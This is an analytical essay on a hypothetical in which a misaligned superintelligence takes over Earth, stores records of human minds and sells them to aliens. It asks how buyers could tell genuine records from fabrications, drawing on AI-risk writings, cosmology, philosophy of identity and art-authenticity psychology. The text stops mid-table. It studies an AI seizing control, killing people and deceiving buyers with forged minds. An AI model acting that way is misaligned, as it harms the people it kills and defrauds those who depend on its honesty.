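# How alien buyers could tell real human minds from fabricated ones

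## The proposed sale of human minds to aliens

Some writers on AI risk have suggested that a misaligned superintelligence that seized control of Earth might keep records of human minds and, much later, sell copies to an alien civilization. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task, and a misaligned one has goals that differ from those its makers intended. The records would be something like brain scans detailed enough to run as software. The suggestion usually comes up in arguments about whether an AI takeover would kill everyone. But an AI able to do all this could presumably invent humanlike minds too, which raises the question of how a buyer would know that the minds on offer came from people who had lived.

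In this report, the seller is the AI and the buyer is the alien civilization, which may have a superintelligence of its own. The takeover is the moment after which the seller controls everything on Earth and everything that leaves it. A genuine original is a mind, or a faithful record of one, that derives causally from a particular human who lived on Earth. A fabricated mind is a humanlike mind that the seller made and that derives from no particular person. An item's provenance is its causal history from its origin to the buyer.

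### Who has proposed it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story most directly in *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The AI keeps records of the humans who once lived and sends out probes to harvest the energy of every star it can reach. The probes meet aliens who are defended by their own superintelligence. Some of those aliens want a copy of the record of Earth, for reasons Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, and run digital humans for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the most plausible story they know in which humanity goes on living after such an AI arrives, but they don't consider it a happy one, since the digitized humans end up in an "alien zoo". They mostly expect the AI simply to kill everyone. They also mention two forms a record might take, preserved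 brains or a digital file of how people's atoms used to be arranged. The difference would matter to a buyer because only the preserved brains are physically from Earth.

Soares had already discussed such a sale in 2023, in the comments on his post *But why would the AI kill us?*. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, objected that a takeover is reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but with a probability nearer 50% than 99%. He argued that sparing humans would take so little that even a faint preference for it would be enough. An AI might have that preference, he thought, because it cared slightly about the civilization that made it, or because some arguments in decision theory favour cooperating with distant agents. Soares brought up aliens, granting that an AI might plausibly store people's brain-states and find alien buyers for them. Later in the thread he listed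 this idea among several "galaxy-brained" retorts that he found relatively implausible, though he disclaimed high confidence. Another reader asked why aliens would want a human zoo any more than the AI itself would, then suggested that there may be a great many aliens, so some might care even if the average one does not.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, gives outside payment a larger role. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he argues that an AI with little or no concern for people might still keep them alive because other powerful entities would compensate it. Those entities could be aliens that the AI meets or partners in acausal trade, a deal between parties who never communicate but can each predict what the other would do. They would mainly be paying for the survival of living people. A commenter on the post described something closer to a sale of records, pointing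 out that when the AI has to decide, it doesn't yet know who is out there or what they want, and that an upload can be traded to the widest variety of beings. Some buyers might even prefer a pristine copy held in stasis to the descendants of people who had lived for millions of years under the AI.

Alexey Turchin wrote *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) for a future AI to read early in its development. It gives around 40 arguments that preserving humanity would serve almost any goal the AI might have. One is a "great universal deal" among humans, the AI and other intelligences, including aliens, under which each preserves the life and values of its creators. Another is that extermination is irreversible and can always be done later. The same reasoning would apply to deleting the records, although Turchin's main concern is living people.

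In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt put about 75% on trade giving AIs enough incentive to keep humans alive, provided that the AIs care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for some other outcome. A commenter there thought trade was well under 50% likely to save people from something like death, and said the figure was above 1% only because the commenter's own model might be wrong. In a Twitter reply to Greenblatt, which a reader copied into the discussion, Soares doubts that a sale of backups to aliens deserves a probability above 50%, because the outcome looks "somewhat specific and narrow". These figures measure slightly different things. Greenblatt's 75% includes deals with parties the AI never meets, so it is not an estimate of the chance that aliens buy human minds.

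### How far away the buyers would be

The best-known attempt to estimate the distance to other expanding civilizations is Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They model what they call "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a constant speed, visibly change the space they control, and stop only where they run into each other. The model has three parameters:

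- The first describes how the chance of such a civilization appearing grows with time. It comes from the hard-steps model of evolution, in which life must pass through several transitions that would each normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. With *n* such steps, the chance of completing them all within a time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle value for the power.
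- The second is the overall rate of appearance. They get it by treating humanity's present date as a typical birth date for a grabby civilization.
- The third is the speed of expansion. Slow expanders would show up as huge altered regions in the sky. Nobody sees any, and the likeliest explanation within the model is that they travel at more than half the speed of light, so that most places from which observers could see them are places they have already taken.

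From these inputs, Hanson and colleagues estimate that each grabby civilization will end up with between 10⁵ and 3×10⁷ galaxies, and that humanity's descendants could meet such a civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. With expansion at half the speed of light and a power of 6, half of the simulated meetings happen between 0.49 and 2.2 billion years from now, and 1% happen within 19 million years.

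Their galaxy counts imply a spacing. At their figure of about 7×10⁷ galaxies per cubic gigaparsec (a cube 3.26 billion light-years on a side), 10⁵ galaxies fill a cube about 370 million light-years across, and 3×10⁷ fill one about 2.5 billion light-years across. The seller and the buyer would meet near the border, perhaps halfway. A buyer who wanted to inspect Earth before paying would then have to travel very roughly 200 million to 1.2 billion light-years, to a planet the seller had controlled for hundreds of millions of years.

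Astronomers and biologists have criticized the model's basic assumptions. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) uses the geological record to challenge the core assumptions of hard steps, and proposes an alternative in which something like humans was a more predictable result. It does not claim to have falsified hard steps. The astronomer David Kipping has also objected to the reliance on hard steps. He suggested that planets around small red stars may be uninhabitable, which would make humanity's early arrival much less puzzling, and complained that no experiment could refute the hypothesis of aliens who travel at nearly the speed of light. Hanson replied in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, on Overcoming Bias, that ocean worlds seem immune to most of the problems of small stars, and that the high speed is inferred from the fact that we see no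 aliens.

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, has since built a simpler model without hard steps. Its parameters are the rate at which galaxies launch a self-spreading technology, the speed at which it spreads, and the earliest date at which it can start. If launches could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, a technology spreading at a tenth of the speed of light would need about one launch per million galaxies to fill half the universe by today. Near the speed of light, it would need one per billion. People could be living in the empty half of a half-full universe, but Kipping, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), answers that the half-full state is the tipping point of a rapid transition, and that slightly higher rates fill nearly everything.

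If the universe is no more than half full, Kipping's thresholds give a minimum typical spacing, which can be compared with the spacing from the older model.

| Model and case | Galaxies per expanding civilization | Implied spacing (light-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson and colleagues, low end | 10⁵ | 0.37 billion |
| Hanson and colleagues, high end | 3×10⁷ | 2.5 billion |
| Kipping, a tenth of the speed of light | at least 10⁶ | at least 1.5 billion |
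| Kipping, near the speed of light | at least 10⁹ | at least 15 billion |

(The spacings are cube roots of the volume per civilization, at each paper's own density of galaxies and today's scale of the universe. They are good to a factor of a few at best.)

There may also be no expanding buyers. Tristan Cook reran the Hanson model in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* and found that the answer depends on how we reason from our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, which favours worlds with more observers like us, Cook is almost certain that there are many grabby civilizations in the region that a spacecraft or signal from Earth could still reach. Under the self-sampling assumption, by which we reason as if we were randomly drawn from the observers who actually exist, he is about 85% confident that there are none. The second result reverses if it is certain that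 planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. Philosophers have not settled which assumption is right, so whether a market exists is about as uncertain as how far away it is.

Buyers could be closer for two reasons. First, a civilization need not expand to be a customer, because the seller's probes would come to it. If there were a thousand quiet civilizations for every grabby one, the nearest would be about ten times closer. But Hanson and colleagues assume that a quiet civilization lasts a million years, which they regard as generous, and most would then be gone before the probes arrived. Second, expansion might be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the empty sky is evidence against loud civilizations but does not rule out quiet expansion by machines. In that case, the empty sky is much weaker evidence about how near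 the buyers are. Still, on most of these estimates, the sale happens hundreds of millions of years after the takeover and very far from Earth.

### The problem of proof

At that meeting, only the seller knows where its minds came from. The buyer has probably never been to Earth, and nearly everything it could examine, including the minds, their documents and any Earth rocks or preserved tissue, has been in the seller's possession since the takeover. The seller gains from being believed whether or not it is telling the truth.

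Nobody appears to have published an analysis of how alien buyers could verify what they were buying, though two discussions come close. One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggested that a cheap fake could probably satisfy a preference for living humans, as a plush toy can stand in for a pet, because many actual desires don't require the real thing. The comment doesn't address whether buyers could tell the difference. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes sending a message, while people still control the transmitters, that advises aliens never to run or build anything based on later signals from Earth. Buyers would have to run a mind to question it, so those who took this advice might refuse to question the minds at all.

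Probability theory offers a simple test for any proof the seller might present. Write *G* for the hypothesis that the minds are genuine, *F* for the hypothesis that the seller fabricated them, and *E* for a piece of evidence. Then

$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(F \mid E)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid F)}$$

The left side of the equation is the posterior odds, the buyer's odds that the minds are genuine after seeing the evidence. They equal the prior odds, the buyer's odds beforehand, times the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the minds are genuine than if they are fabricated. The prior depends partly on whether inventing minds costs a seller less than preserving them. How sure the buyer has to be depends on the price.

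Suppose the buyer starts with a 20% chance that the minds are genuine, or odds of 1 to 4. The seller hands over an archive of letters, photographs and medical records that agree with the minds' memories. An honest seller would have such an archive, say, 99% of the time, and a fabricating superintelligence could write one 98% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01, which raises the buyer's estimate from 20% to 20.2%. Now suppose the seller presents something that an honest seller would also have 99% of the time, but that a fabricator could produce only 1% of the time. The ratio is 99, which raises the estimate from 20% to 96%.

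More forgeable evidence doesn't help much either. If the 98% is really the chance that the seller is a competent forger, then a competent forger gets all hundred archives right, and the whole collection has a ratio of about 1.01, the same as a single archive. A buyer who mistakenly treated each archive as an independent trial of the seller's skill would multiply that ratio by itself for all hundred, get about 2.8, and conclude that the chance had risen to 41%. Leaving out easy evidence does hurt a seller somewhat. In the example, an honest seller lacks an archive 1% of the time and a fabricator 2%, so a missing archive halves the odds and lowers the chance from 20% to 11%. Every seller therefore has a reason to supply the archive, and the buyer learns almost nothing from receiving it.

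The chance that a fabricator could have produced the evidence is hard to estimate because it depends on the seller's abilities. The buyer's best guide is probably its own abilities. The buyer should assume that the seller can fake anything the buyer could, but a more capable seller could also fake evidence that the buyer would wrongly accept as proof.

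## What makes a mind a genuine original, and why a buyer might care

A seller who advertises "real human minds" could mean several things by it, and some would be much harder to prove than others. Suppose that one of the minds on offer is Marta, who drove a bus in Porto before the takeover. The seller could make five claims about Marta and the minds that come with her. They run from weakest to strongest:

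1. Typicality: these minds are typical of a species that existed.
2. Membership: each mind comes from the real population of that species, though the seller may not say from whom.
3. Identity: this mind is a particular person who lived, namely Marta.
4. Integrity: nobody has altered it.
5. Exclusivity: the seller has sold no other copy.

The order assumes that the seller adds each claim to the ones above it. Most of the claims are otherwise independent. A thousand real people from one monastery would satisfy membership without being typical of humanity, and a fabricated mind sold only once satisfies exclusivity. A fabricator that had studied billions of people could also satisfy typicality, by inventing minds that match the species on every average it had measured.

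To be a genuine original, a mind must have membership and enough integrity for the record to be faithful. It doesn't need a name, so a seller that had lost all the labels in its archive could still have only genuine originals to sell.

A claim of integrity has to specify a starting date. The seller might have scanned Marta on the day of the takeover and left the file untouched, or it might have run her for a thousand years before the sale. In the second case she is still Marta, and nobody has edited her, but she has lived most of her life in the seller's custody. A buyer who cares about this would have to ask for a record that nobody has altered or run since the scan.

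Exclusivity differs from the rest because it depends on what happens to other copies, not on the mind itself. Copying a file doesn't change it, so a buyer couldn't tell from Marta's record whether another civilization already has her. Nothing in the record could stop the seller from selling her again next year, either.

### Whether anyone could forge a stored mind

"The same mind" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* distinguishes qualitative from numerical identity. Things are qualitatively identical to the extent that they share properties, so two poodles are more alike in this sense than a poodle and a Great Dane. Numerical identity is the relation that everything has only to itself, so numerically identical minds are one mind. A good enough fabrication could be qualitatively identical to Marta and still be somebody else.

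Under Leibniz's law, if *x* and *y* are numerically identical, everything true of *x* is true of *y*. A buyer can therefore use a difference to rule out identity. If Marta was left-handed on the day of the scan and the mind on offer was right-handed that day, they are different people. But no amount of agreement would prove that they are the same person, and a buyer who never met Marta has little to compare the record with.

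A genuine record of a mind, such as a brain scan, is causally connected to the person, though it is no more the person herself than her photograph is. A rough test of that connection is whether the record would have been different if she had been. If Marta had hated the sea instead of loving it, a scan would have recorded a woman who hated the sea, but a mind that the seller invented would have been the same. In a faithful record, nearly everything about the mind depends on her in this way. The test explains what "derived from" means, but the buyer can't carry it out, because no one can go back and change Marta.

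Art has a similar puzzle. A forger can fake Rembrandt's *Lucretia*, but it seems impossible to fake Haydn's *London Symphony*, because anyone who writes out the right notes has written out the symphony. Nelson Goodman, in *Languages of Art* (1968), called a work autographic if "even the most exact duplication of it does not thereby count as genuine". Painting is autographic, while music and literature are what Goodman called allographic. They have a notation, and any copy with the right notes or letters is the work, no matter who made it or when.

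A preserved brain would be like a painting, since even an atom-for-atom duplicate would not be the tissue that was once in Marta's head. A digital record looks more like a text, because it is a string of symbols and any exact copy is as good as the first. On this view, nobody could forge Marta's record, because an exact copy would also be her record.

That is little comfort to a buyer, because a fabricator needn't copy an existing record. The philosopher Peter Lamarque calls a fake of an existing work a "referential forgery" and holds that music and literature cannot have any. *Literary Indiscernibles, Referential Forgery, and the Possibility of Allographic Art* disputes his argument. But even if Lamarque is right, someone can still pass off a new symphony as Haydn's. Han van Meegeren did the equivalent with a painting. *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012)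 recounts how his *The Disciples at Emmaus* passed for a Vermeer, and how its value collapsed when the truth came out. Nobody could have caught him by comparing the picture with the original, because there was none. An invented bus driver from Porto would be a forgery of this type.

Etching is probably the best comparison for a digital record. Goodman counted it as autographic even though one plate yields many prints. Each print from that plate is an original, but a perfect imitation from another plate is a forgery. Similarly, there could be a million genuine records of Marta, each genuine because a chain of copying connects it to her brain.

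### Hard cases

#### Coincidental duplicates

In his 1986 lecture *Knowing One's Own Mind*, Donald Davidson imagined a likeness of himself without his history. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, walks home, seems to recognize Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson argued that it recognizes nobody, because it has never met anyone, and he didn't see how it could mean anything by its words or have any thoughts.

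Ruth Millikan's *On Swampkinds* discusses Swampman alongside a similar case of her own, in which randomly moving molecules happen to form somebody's double. Millikan thinks the double might be conscious just as the person is, but would have no beliefs or hopes because it has the wrong evolutionary history. Plenty of philosophers disagree and think Swampman would have thoughts like anyone else. The buyer doesn't have to take a side. Swampman is not a genuine original either way, since nothing about it depends on what Davidson was like.

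Davidson's argument also wouldn't show that a fabricated mind's words and thoughts are meaningless. The seller would have modelled the mind's words and concepts on those of actual people, so its use of "water" would have a history, though an indirect one.

A real Swampman is too unlikely to worry about. The human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. A record with only one bit per synapse could take 2 to the power of 10¹⁴ different forms. Vast numbers of those forms would amount to the same person, but a seller that invented minds without consulting Marta's records still would not produce her mind by luck. A detailed match with a real person therefore means that information about that person got into the mind somehow, though not necessarily through a brain scan.

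#### Reconstructions

Suppose the seller never scanned Marta but builds a mind that fits her letters, her messages and a lot of video of her. A mind like this, built from partial traces of a real person with guesswork in the gaps, is a reconstruction. It passes the causal test for whatever the traces show. If Marta had hated the sea and written about it, the reconstruction would hate the sea too. It fails the test for anything she never wrote down or showed on camera.

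Ten million words of letters and diaries, which is more than almost anyone writes, take up about 60 megabytes. The one-bit-per-synapse record takes up about 12 terabytes, or 200,000 times as much. The seller would have to guess less than this ratio suggests, because much of a brain's contents are common to all humans and could be filled in from other people. But two quite different women could have written Marta's letters, and the seller would have to choose between them.

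So a reconstruction lies between a genuine original and a fabrication, and it is closer to an original the more of the mind the traces determine. A seller could truthfully say that it "comes from" Marta even if only parts of it do, so a careful buyer would ask which parts.

#### Duplicates and multiple sales

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes duplicates with a full causal history. A machine on Earth scans a traveller's body and destroys it, and another machine on Mars builds a replica out of new matter. In a variation, the scanner leaves the traveller alive, so two people remember stepping into it. They can't both be numerically identical with the traveller, because they are not identical with each other.

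Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character, rather than identity. He thought the continuity could have any cause. A person can be continuous with more than one successor. If Parfit is right and a seller makes ten copies of Marta's record, each copy preserves what mattered about her, and the buyer of one is no worse off because the others exist.

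Robert Nozick gave a different answer in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). On his "closest continuer" theory, a later person is the same person as an earlier one only if the later person's properties depend causally on the earlier person's and no other candidate continues the earlier person equally well or better. If the seller has an equally good copy of Marta running elsewhere, neither copy is Marta, even if both are perfect. To establish that a copy is Marta, a buyer who accepted this theory would have to show that no equally good or better copy exists elsewhere, which inspecting the record can't do.

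Causal derivation avoids this problem because every faithful copy of Marta's record derives from her, however many there are. This is a good reason to define a genuine original by its causal history and leave the debate about personal identity open. That debate still matters to whether Marta herself survives. Soares thinks that most versions of the scheme involve a step that people would ordinarily call death. He asks what becomes of that concept if the seller sells several copies of a person, if a copy first runs billions of years later, or if the aliens distort the mind before restoring it. A buyer could therefore spoil a record that had perfect integrity when the seller delivered it.

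#### People from a simulated Earth

The hardest case is a person who grew up inside the seller's simulation of Earth. The seller might simulate Porto down to its weather, schools, gossip and bus timetables, and a girl called Inês might be born there and live to forty. Her memories would come from things that happened to her rather than from the seller, and she would have had parents who brought her up. If the simulation is good enough for her to have a mind at all, she is as much a person as Marta is.

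But Inês never lived on Earth. If Earth's Porto had been different in some way the seller never recorded, Inês would be the same. She therefore counts as a fabricated mind under the definition used here, although "fabricated" is a misleading word for a person with forty years of her own history. She fails membership and identity. She could satisfy typicality if the simulation were accurate, and could easily satisfy integrity and exclusivity.

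Inês would also sincerely believe that she came from Earth, so the seller would not need to coach her to lie. A mind with invented memories might contain gaps or contradictions where the seller was careless, but everything Inês remembers happened in one consistent world and left traces there.

The distinction is even harder to draw if the seller fills the simulation with scans of real people. Marta could go on living there and would still be a genuine original who had changed through experience. If she then had a simulated son, he would derive from a particular human who lived, but only as any child derives from a parent, and he would not be a continuation or record of her mind. The definition has to exclude him, because otherwise every descendant the seller bred would count as an original. A buyer could reasonably decide that Marta's son is human and should be rescued, but the seller couldn't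 truthfully offer him as someone who had lived on Earth.

### Why origin might matter to a buyer

One reason to care is scientific. Civilizations are so far apart that a buyer would have few to learn from, and human minds could help it work out how evolution shapes language or cooperation and what the next civilization it meets will be like. For this purpose, the minds need only be typical of humans, because the buyer could learn as much from invented minds as from real ones if it somehow knew they were accurate in every respect.

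The buyer would have difficulty knowing that, because invented minds contain, at best, what the seller knows about humans. To find out something the seller never measured, the buyer needs minds that evolution actually produced. So a scientific buyer would want proof of membership and integrity, and some assurance that the seller had not picked an unusual sample. It could tolerate a few fakes. With 1,000 minds drawn at random, an estimate of how common a trait was would usually be accurate to within about 3 percentage points, and ten fakes could shift it by at most one more point. The buyer wouldn't need anyone's name, and the data would be just as accurate if the seller also sold the minds to others.

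Another buyer might want to rescue people who lost their world in the takeover and give them somewhere decent to live. This buyer would need membership to hold for every mind, because paying for a fake wouldn't rescue a victim. Identity would matter if the buyer wanted to reunite families, and integrity would matter because an edited Marta might be too different from the woman who was wronged.

A compassionate buyer has a practical reason to ask about origin even if it thinks that origin makes no moral difference. If the buyer cares about suffering in general, and Inês is conscious and miserable in the seller's custody, she seems to need rescuing as much as Marta does. But the number of people who lived on Earth is fixed, whereas the seller could produce people like Inês without limit for as long as someone paid for their release. The buyer would also want more than exclusivity. Buying one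 copy of Marta doesn't help the copies that the seller keeps, so a full rescue would require the seller to hand over or delete every one.

Finally, a buyer might value the original mind itself. The usual starting point is *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), in which the political philosopher G. A. Cohen defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when the replacement would be worth more. Someone may value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to them, and not merely for the amount of value in it. Cohen also briefly considers the idea that people should accept some things as given instead of reshaping everything to suit themselves.

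This gives a buyer less reason to prefer originals than one might expect. Cohen's bias favours valuable things that already exist, and Inês exists once the seller has made her. Someone with Cohen's attitude would refuse to delete either her or Marta to make room for a better mind. The special relation gives the buyer no reason either, since aliens have no history with anyone from Porto. The best reason to prefer originals comes from the idea of accepting things as given. A mind that the seller designed to please a customer is about as far from given as a mind can be, and so is a real one that the seller has edited. A buyer who thought this way would want proof of membership and integrity.

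Philosophers have explained Cohen's examples in several other ways, and the explanations differ in what they imply for an alien:

- Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, observes that a consequentialist can handle many of the examples by treating historical significance as a source of final value, meaning that it makes a thing worth having for its own sake. This does favour Marta over Inês. The buyer would need membership, or identity if the significance belongs to someone in particular, as with a record of Isaac Newton.
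- Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, traces the reason to preserve things to psychological attachment, because breaking an attachment hurts. Aliens who had never met a human would have no attachment to break, though they might form one after the sale, and could form it to Inês as easily as to Marta.
- Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, finds problems both in versions of the view that rest on a thing's existence and in versions that rest on people's attitudes. Nebel suggests that an "object-affecting" version can solve them. If what counts is the effect on the object, buying one more copy of a record that the seller would have kept anyway preserves nothing.

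Exclusivity matters mainly to a buyer who wants to own something nobody else has. It might also matter to a follower of Nozick, and would certainly matter to anyone who planned to resell. Together, these motives determine the originality premium, which is how much more a buyer would pay for a genuine original than for an equally convincing fabrication.

### How people value originals

Nobody can survey alien buyers, but psychologists have measured a preference for originals in humans. George Newman and Paul Bloom's *Art and authenticity* (2012), the central paper, reports five experiments on why people value an original artwork more than an identical duplicate. Newman and Bloom tested two explanations. People might value the creative act that produced the work ("performance") or the artist's physical contact with it ("contagion").

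In the experiment on performance, as Jarrett describes it, 180 people estimated the value of two similar paintings of a covered bridge. Half of them learned that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence, and they gave the two pictures similar values. The other half learned that one artist had seen the other's picture and copied it. They valued the copy especially low and the first picture especially high. The participants objected to copying rather than to likeness itself. It is hard to say how this applies to an invented human mind, which imitates a whole species rather than copying one person.

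In the experiment on contagion, 256 participants read about either a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture. A hands-on process raised the value of the sculpture much more than a process that relied on machinery, but the choice of process made far less difference to the value of the furniture. The effect was stronger when the sculptor made only one piece. *The duality of art* (Newman, 2013) adds that people judged an authorized reproduction by the artist's assistant to be worth substantially less than one by the artist. If aliens shared this taste, they would prefer a preserved brain to a digital file, because the file has never been in physical contact with the person.

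Children also prefer some originals to identical copies. In Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom's *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), young children saw a machine that appeared to copy objects. They were less willing to accept an identical replacement for an object they were attached to than for a favourite toy. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, when experimenters asked to copy the object each child took to bed every night, a quarter of the children refused, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back. In a second study, children often valued an object that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II above its copy, but had no such preference when an object was valuable for another reason.

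Hood and Newman later used the copying machine in a study of 241 adults in the United States and India (Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues, 2014, *Individualism and the Extended-Self*). Participants imagined that physicists had built a perfect duplicating machine, and each valued one original and its duplicate. The scores below are averages out of 100 that combine an estimated price, the wish to own the object and the belief that it belongs in a museum.

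| Object | US: original | US: duplicate | India: original | India: duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous artist's painting | 76 | 39 | 70 | 57 |
| John F. Kennedy's sweater | 79 | 29 | 60 | 49 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 | 44 | 73 | 45 |
| Moon rock | 80 | 49 | 76 | 44 |

Americans valued the duplicate sweater at little more than a third of the original. Indians valued it at about four fifths, which was not a statistically significant difference from the original. The two groups were much alike in how they valued the bone and the rock. Gjersoe and colleagues infer that Americans put more value than Indians on things connected with a unique individual, but not on authenticity in general. They then repeated the experiment with 609 people, replacing Kennedy with each participant's favourite living celebrity and giving every original the same price. This time the Indian participants preferred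 the original sweater, but the Americans preferred it more strongly, and the two groups again did not differ on the bone or the rock.

To an alien buyer, a human mind would probably be more like the moon rock than Kennedy's sweater, because it comes from somewhere remote and the buyer has never heard of the person. If anything in this experiment carries over, a buyer might pay extra for a real human mind even if it didn't care whose mind it was.

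Other researchers have questioned both explanations. The philosopher Gregory Currie argued at a seminar, reported on by the British artists' organization a-n, that contagion is too illogical to explain what people are doing, and that an authentic work contains visible evidence of how the artist thought and worked. *The Mind in the Object* reports that the value of symbolic objects in its studies depended on whether they expressed a human mind, and that uniqueness, touch and creative performance could not explain the results.

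Liao, Meskin and Fletcher (2020), in *The Vanity of Small Differences*, point out that a price estimate may only be a guess at what other people would pay. They instead asked 286 visitors at an exhibition of Grayson Perry's tapestries to rate artistic quality. Computer-controlled looms had woven eight copies of each tapestry. Visitors who agreed more strongly that the tapestries contained Perry's essence also rated them higher, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale for each extra point of agreement. Whether visitors thought the tapestries were rare made no detectable difference to their ratings, though it did in an online version with 199 people. Liao and colleagues tried to vary what participants knew about the tapestries before the ratings, but this had little effect in either study, so the findings are only correlations. They still give some reason to doubt that exclusivity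 matters much to someone who sees the object in person.

Some evidence comes from auctions, where Newman and Bloom found that objects from celebrities' estates sold for more the more contact the celebrity had had with them, according to the Yale Daily News' *Contagion beliefs powerful* (2014). The design for a 1,200-participant replication of an earlier experiment on celebrity belongings received approval in May 2025. Chambers (2025), who recommended it in *Does a "contagion effect" explain high valuation of celebrity items?*, notes that the planned sample is several times larger than the original.

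A follow-up by Newman, Daniel Bartels and Rosanna Smith comes closest to the question of minds. Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* describes a small study in which 37 undergraduates read about a student who makes an artwork or a tool, which is destroyed after someone makes an exact duplicate. The undergraduates were less inclined to regard the duplicate as a continuation of the original when it was an artwork. According to Chicago Booth's *Why We'll Invest in a Banksy*, the research found that people see art less as they see most objects and more as they see people. A buyer with these intuitions might reject even an honest seller's genuine digital record of Marta, on the grounds that a duplicate of a person is not the person.

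All this is weak evidence about aliens. The participants were all human, and even among humans the preference for a celebrity's sweater varies a good deal between two countries. Beliefs about contagion may have come from the need to avoid disease, which a civilization of machines would never have had. The experimenters also told everyone which object was the original, whereas the buyer doesn't know which mind is. And a buyer with its own superintelligence may have goals unlike any evolved creature's tastes.

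Newman and Bloom predicted, in a passage that a-n quotes, that the more useful an object is, the less its history matters. This idea depends less on human psychology. An alien would then care little about where human minds came from if it wanted them for some task, though it might care only about their origin if it had no use for them.

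## Whether fabricating human minds is cheaper than preserving them

A seller has a reason to cheat if some buyers would pay extra for real human minds and it can fabricate minds for less than it costs to preserve real ones. The seller has to scan eight billion brains to preserve everyone, store the data until it finds a buyer, and accept any delay to its other plans. To fabricate people, it has to learn what humans are like, generate the minds, and make their stories agree with each other.

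The seller must also do part of the preservation work before the people are gone, without knowing whether anyone will ever buy. It can delay fabrication until a buyer appears, as long as it remembers enough about humans. If the chance of meeting a buyer is 10%, the expected cost of fabricating on demand is a tenth of the full cost, while the seller pays for preservation whether or not a buyer appears.

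### Scanning

The most detailed brain maps come from a process that destroys the brain. Researchers fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, image every slice with an electron microscope, and use software to trace the neurons and find the synapses.

Complete brain maps exist only for small animals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists about ten for a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, and a few for the fruit fly. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents one of the latest, a map of a male fly's central nervous system that includes all 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. The largest mapped pieces of mouse and human brain that Zanichelli and colleagues report are about a cubic millimetre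 each, and people had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the human piece.

The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, one human brain would still cost about $8.6 trillion. Today's fastest electron microscopes can sustain about 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second. A human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres has about 1.2×10²¹ voxels, so one microscope would need 190,000 years to image it. Eight billion brains would take 1.5×10¹⁵ microscope-years.

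No seller could scan everyone's brain in the weeks after a takeover with present-day equipment, but it wouldn't have to. Only fixing the tissue is urgent, and that kills anyone who is still alive. The scanning can then take as long as the seller likes. If the tissue lasted, 15 million of today's microscopes could scan every brain in 100 million years, which is still sooner than most estimates of when the seller would meet a buyer. The seller would presumably build better microscopes.

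### Storage

The piece of human brain came from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy, whose surgeons removed it to reach a deeper part of her brain. Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues cut it into 5,019 slices and found about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses (*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, 2024). The images cover 1.05 cubic millimetres and take up 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes.

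A whole brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. At the same rate, its images would fill 1.6 zettabytes (1.6×10²¹ bytes), about a tenth of the world's total digital storage in 2025, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 16 zettabytes. Assuming slightly different imaging, they estimate that one brain would need 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. They also report a compression method that shrinks such images up to 128-fold, after which neurons can still be traced.

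A wiring map is far smaller, because it discards the images and lists only which neurons connect. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, works out the size of such a list. Each synapse joins two neurons. An identifier for each neuron takes 5 bytes, and another 2 bytes specify which of its terminals is involved, so a synapse takes 14 bytes. With 86 billion neurons and 1,000 synapses per neuron, halved so as not to count each synapse twice, the total is

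$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 86\times10^{9} \times 1{,}000 \times 14 \text{ bytes} \approx 6\times10^{14} \text{ bytes},$$

or 0.6 petabytes. The largest of Nowinski's 72 estimates is 95 petabytes. It assumes more neurons, 30 times as many synapses on each, and a record of every synapse's position and size.

The last column below converts these totals into a weight of silicon. I assume a million atoms per bit, roughly the number a bit occupies in the magnetic layer of a modern hard disk.

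| Record | One brain (bytes) | Eight billion brains (bytes) | Silicon for all eight billion |
|---|---|---|---|
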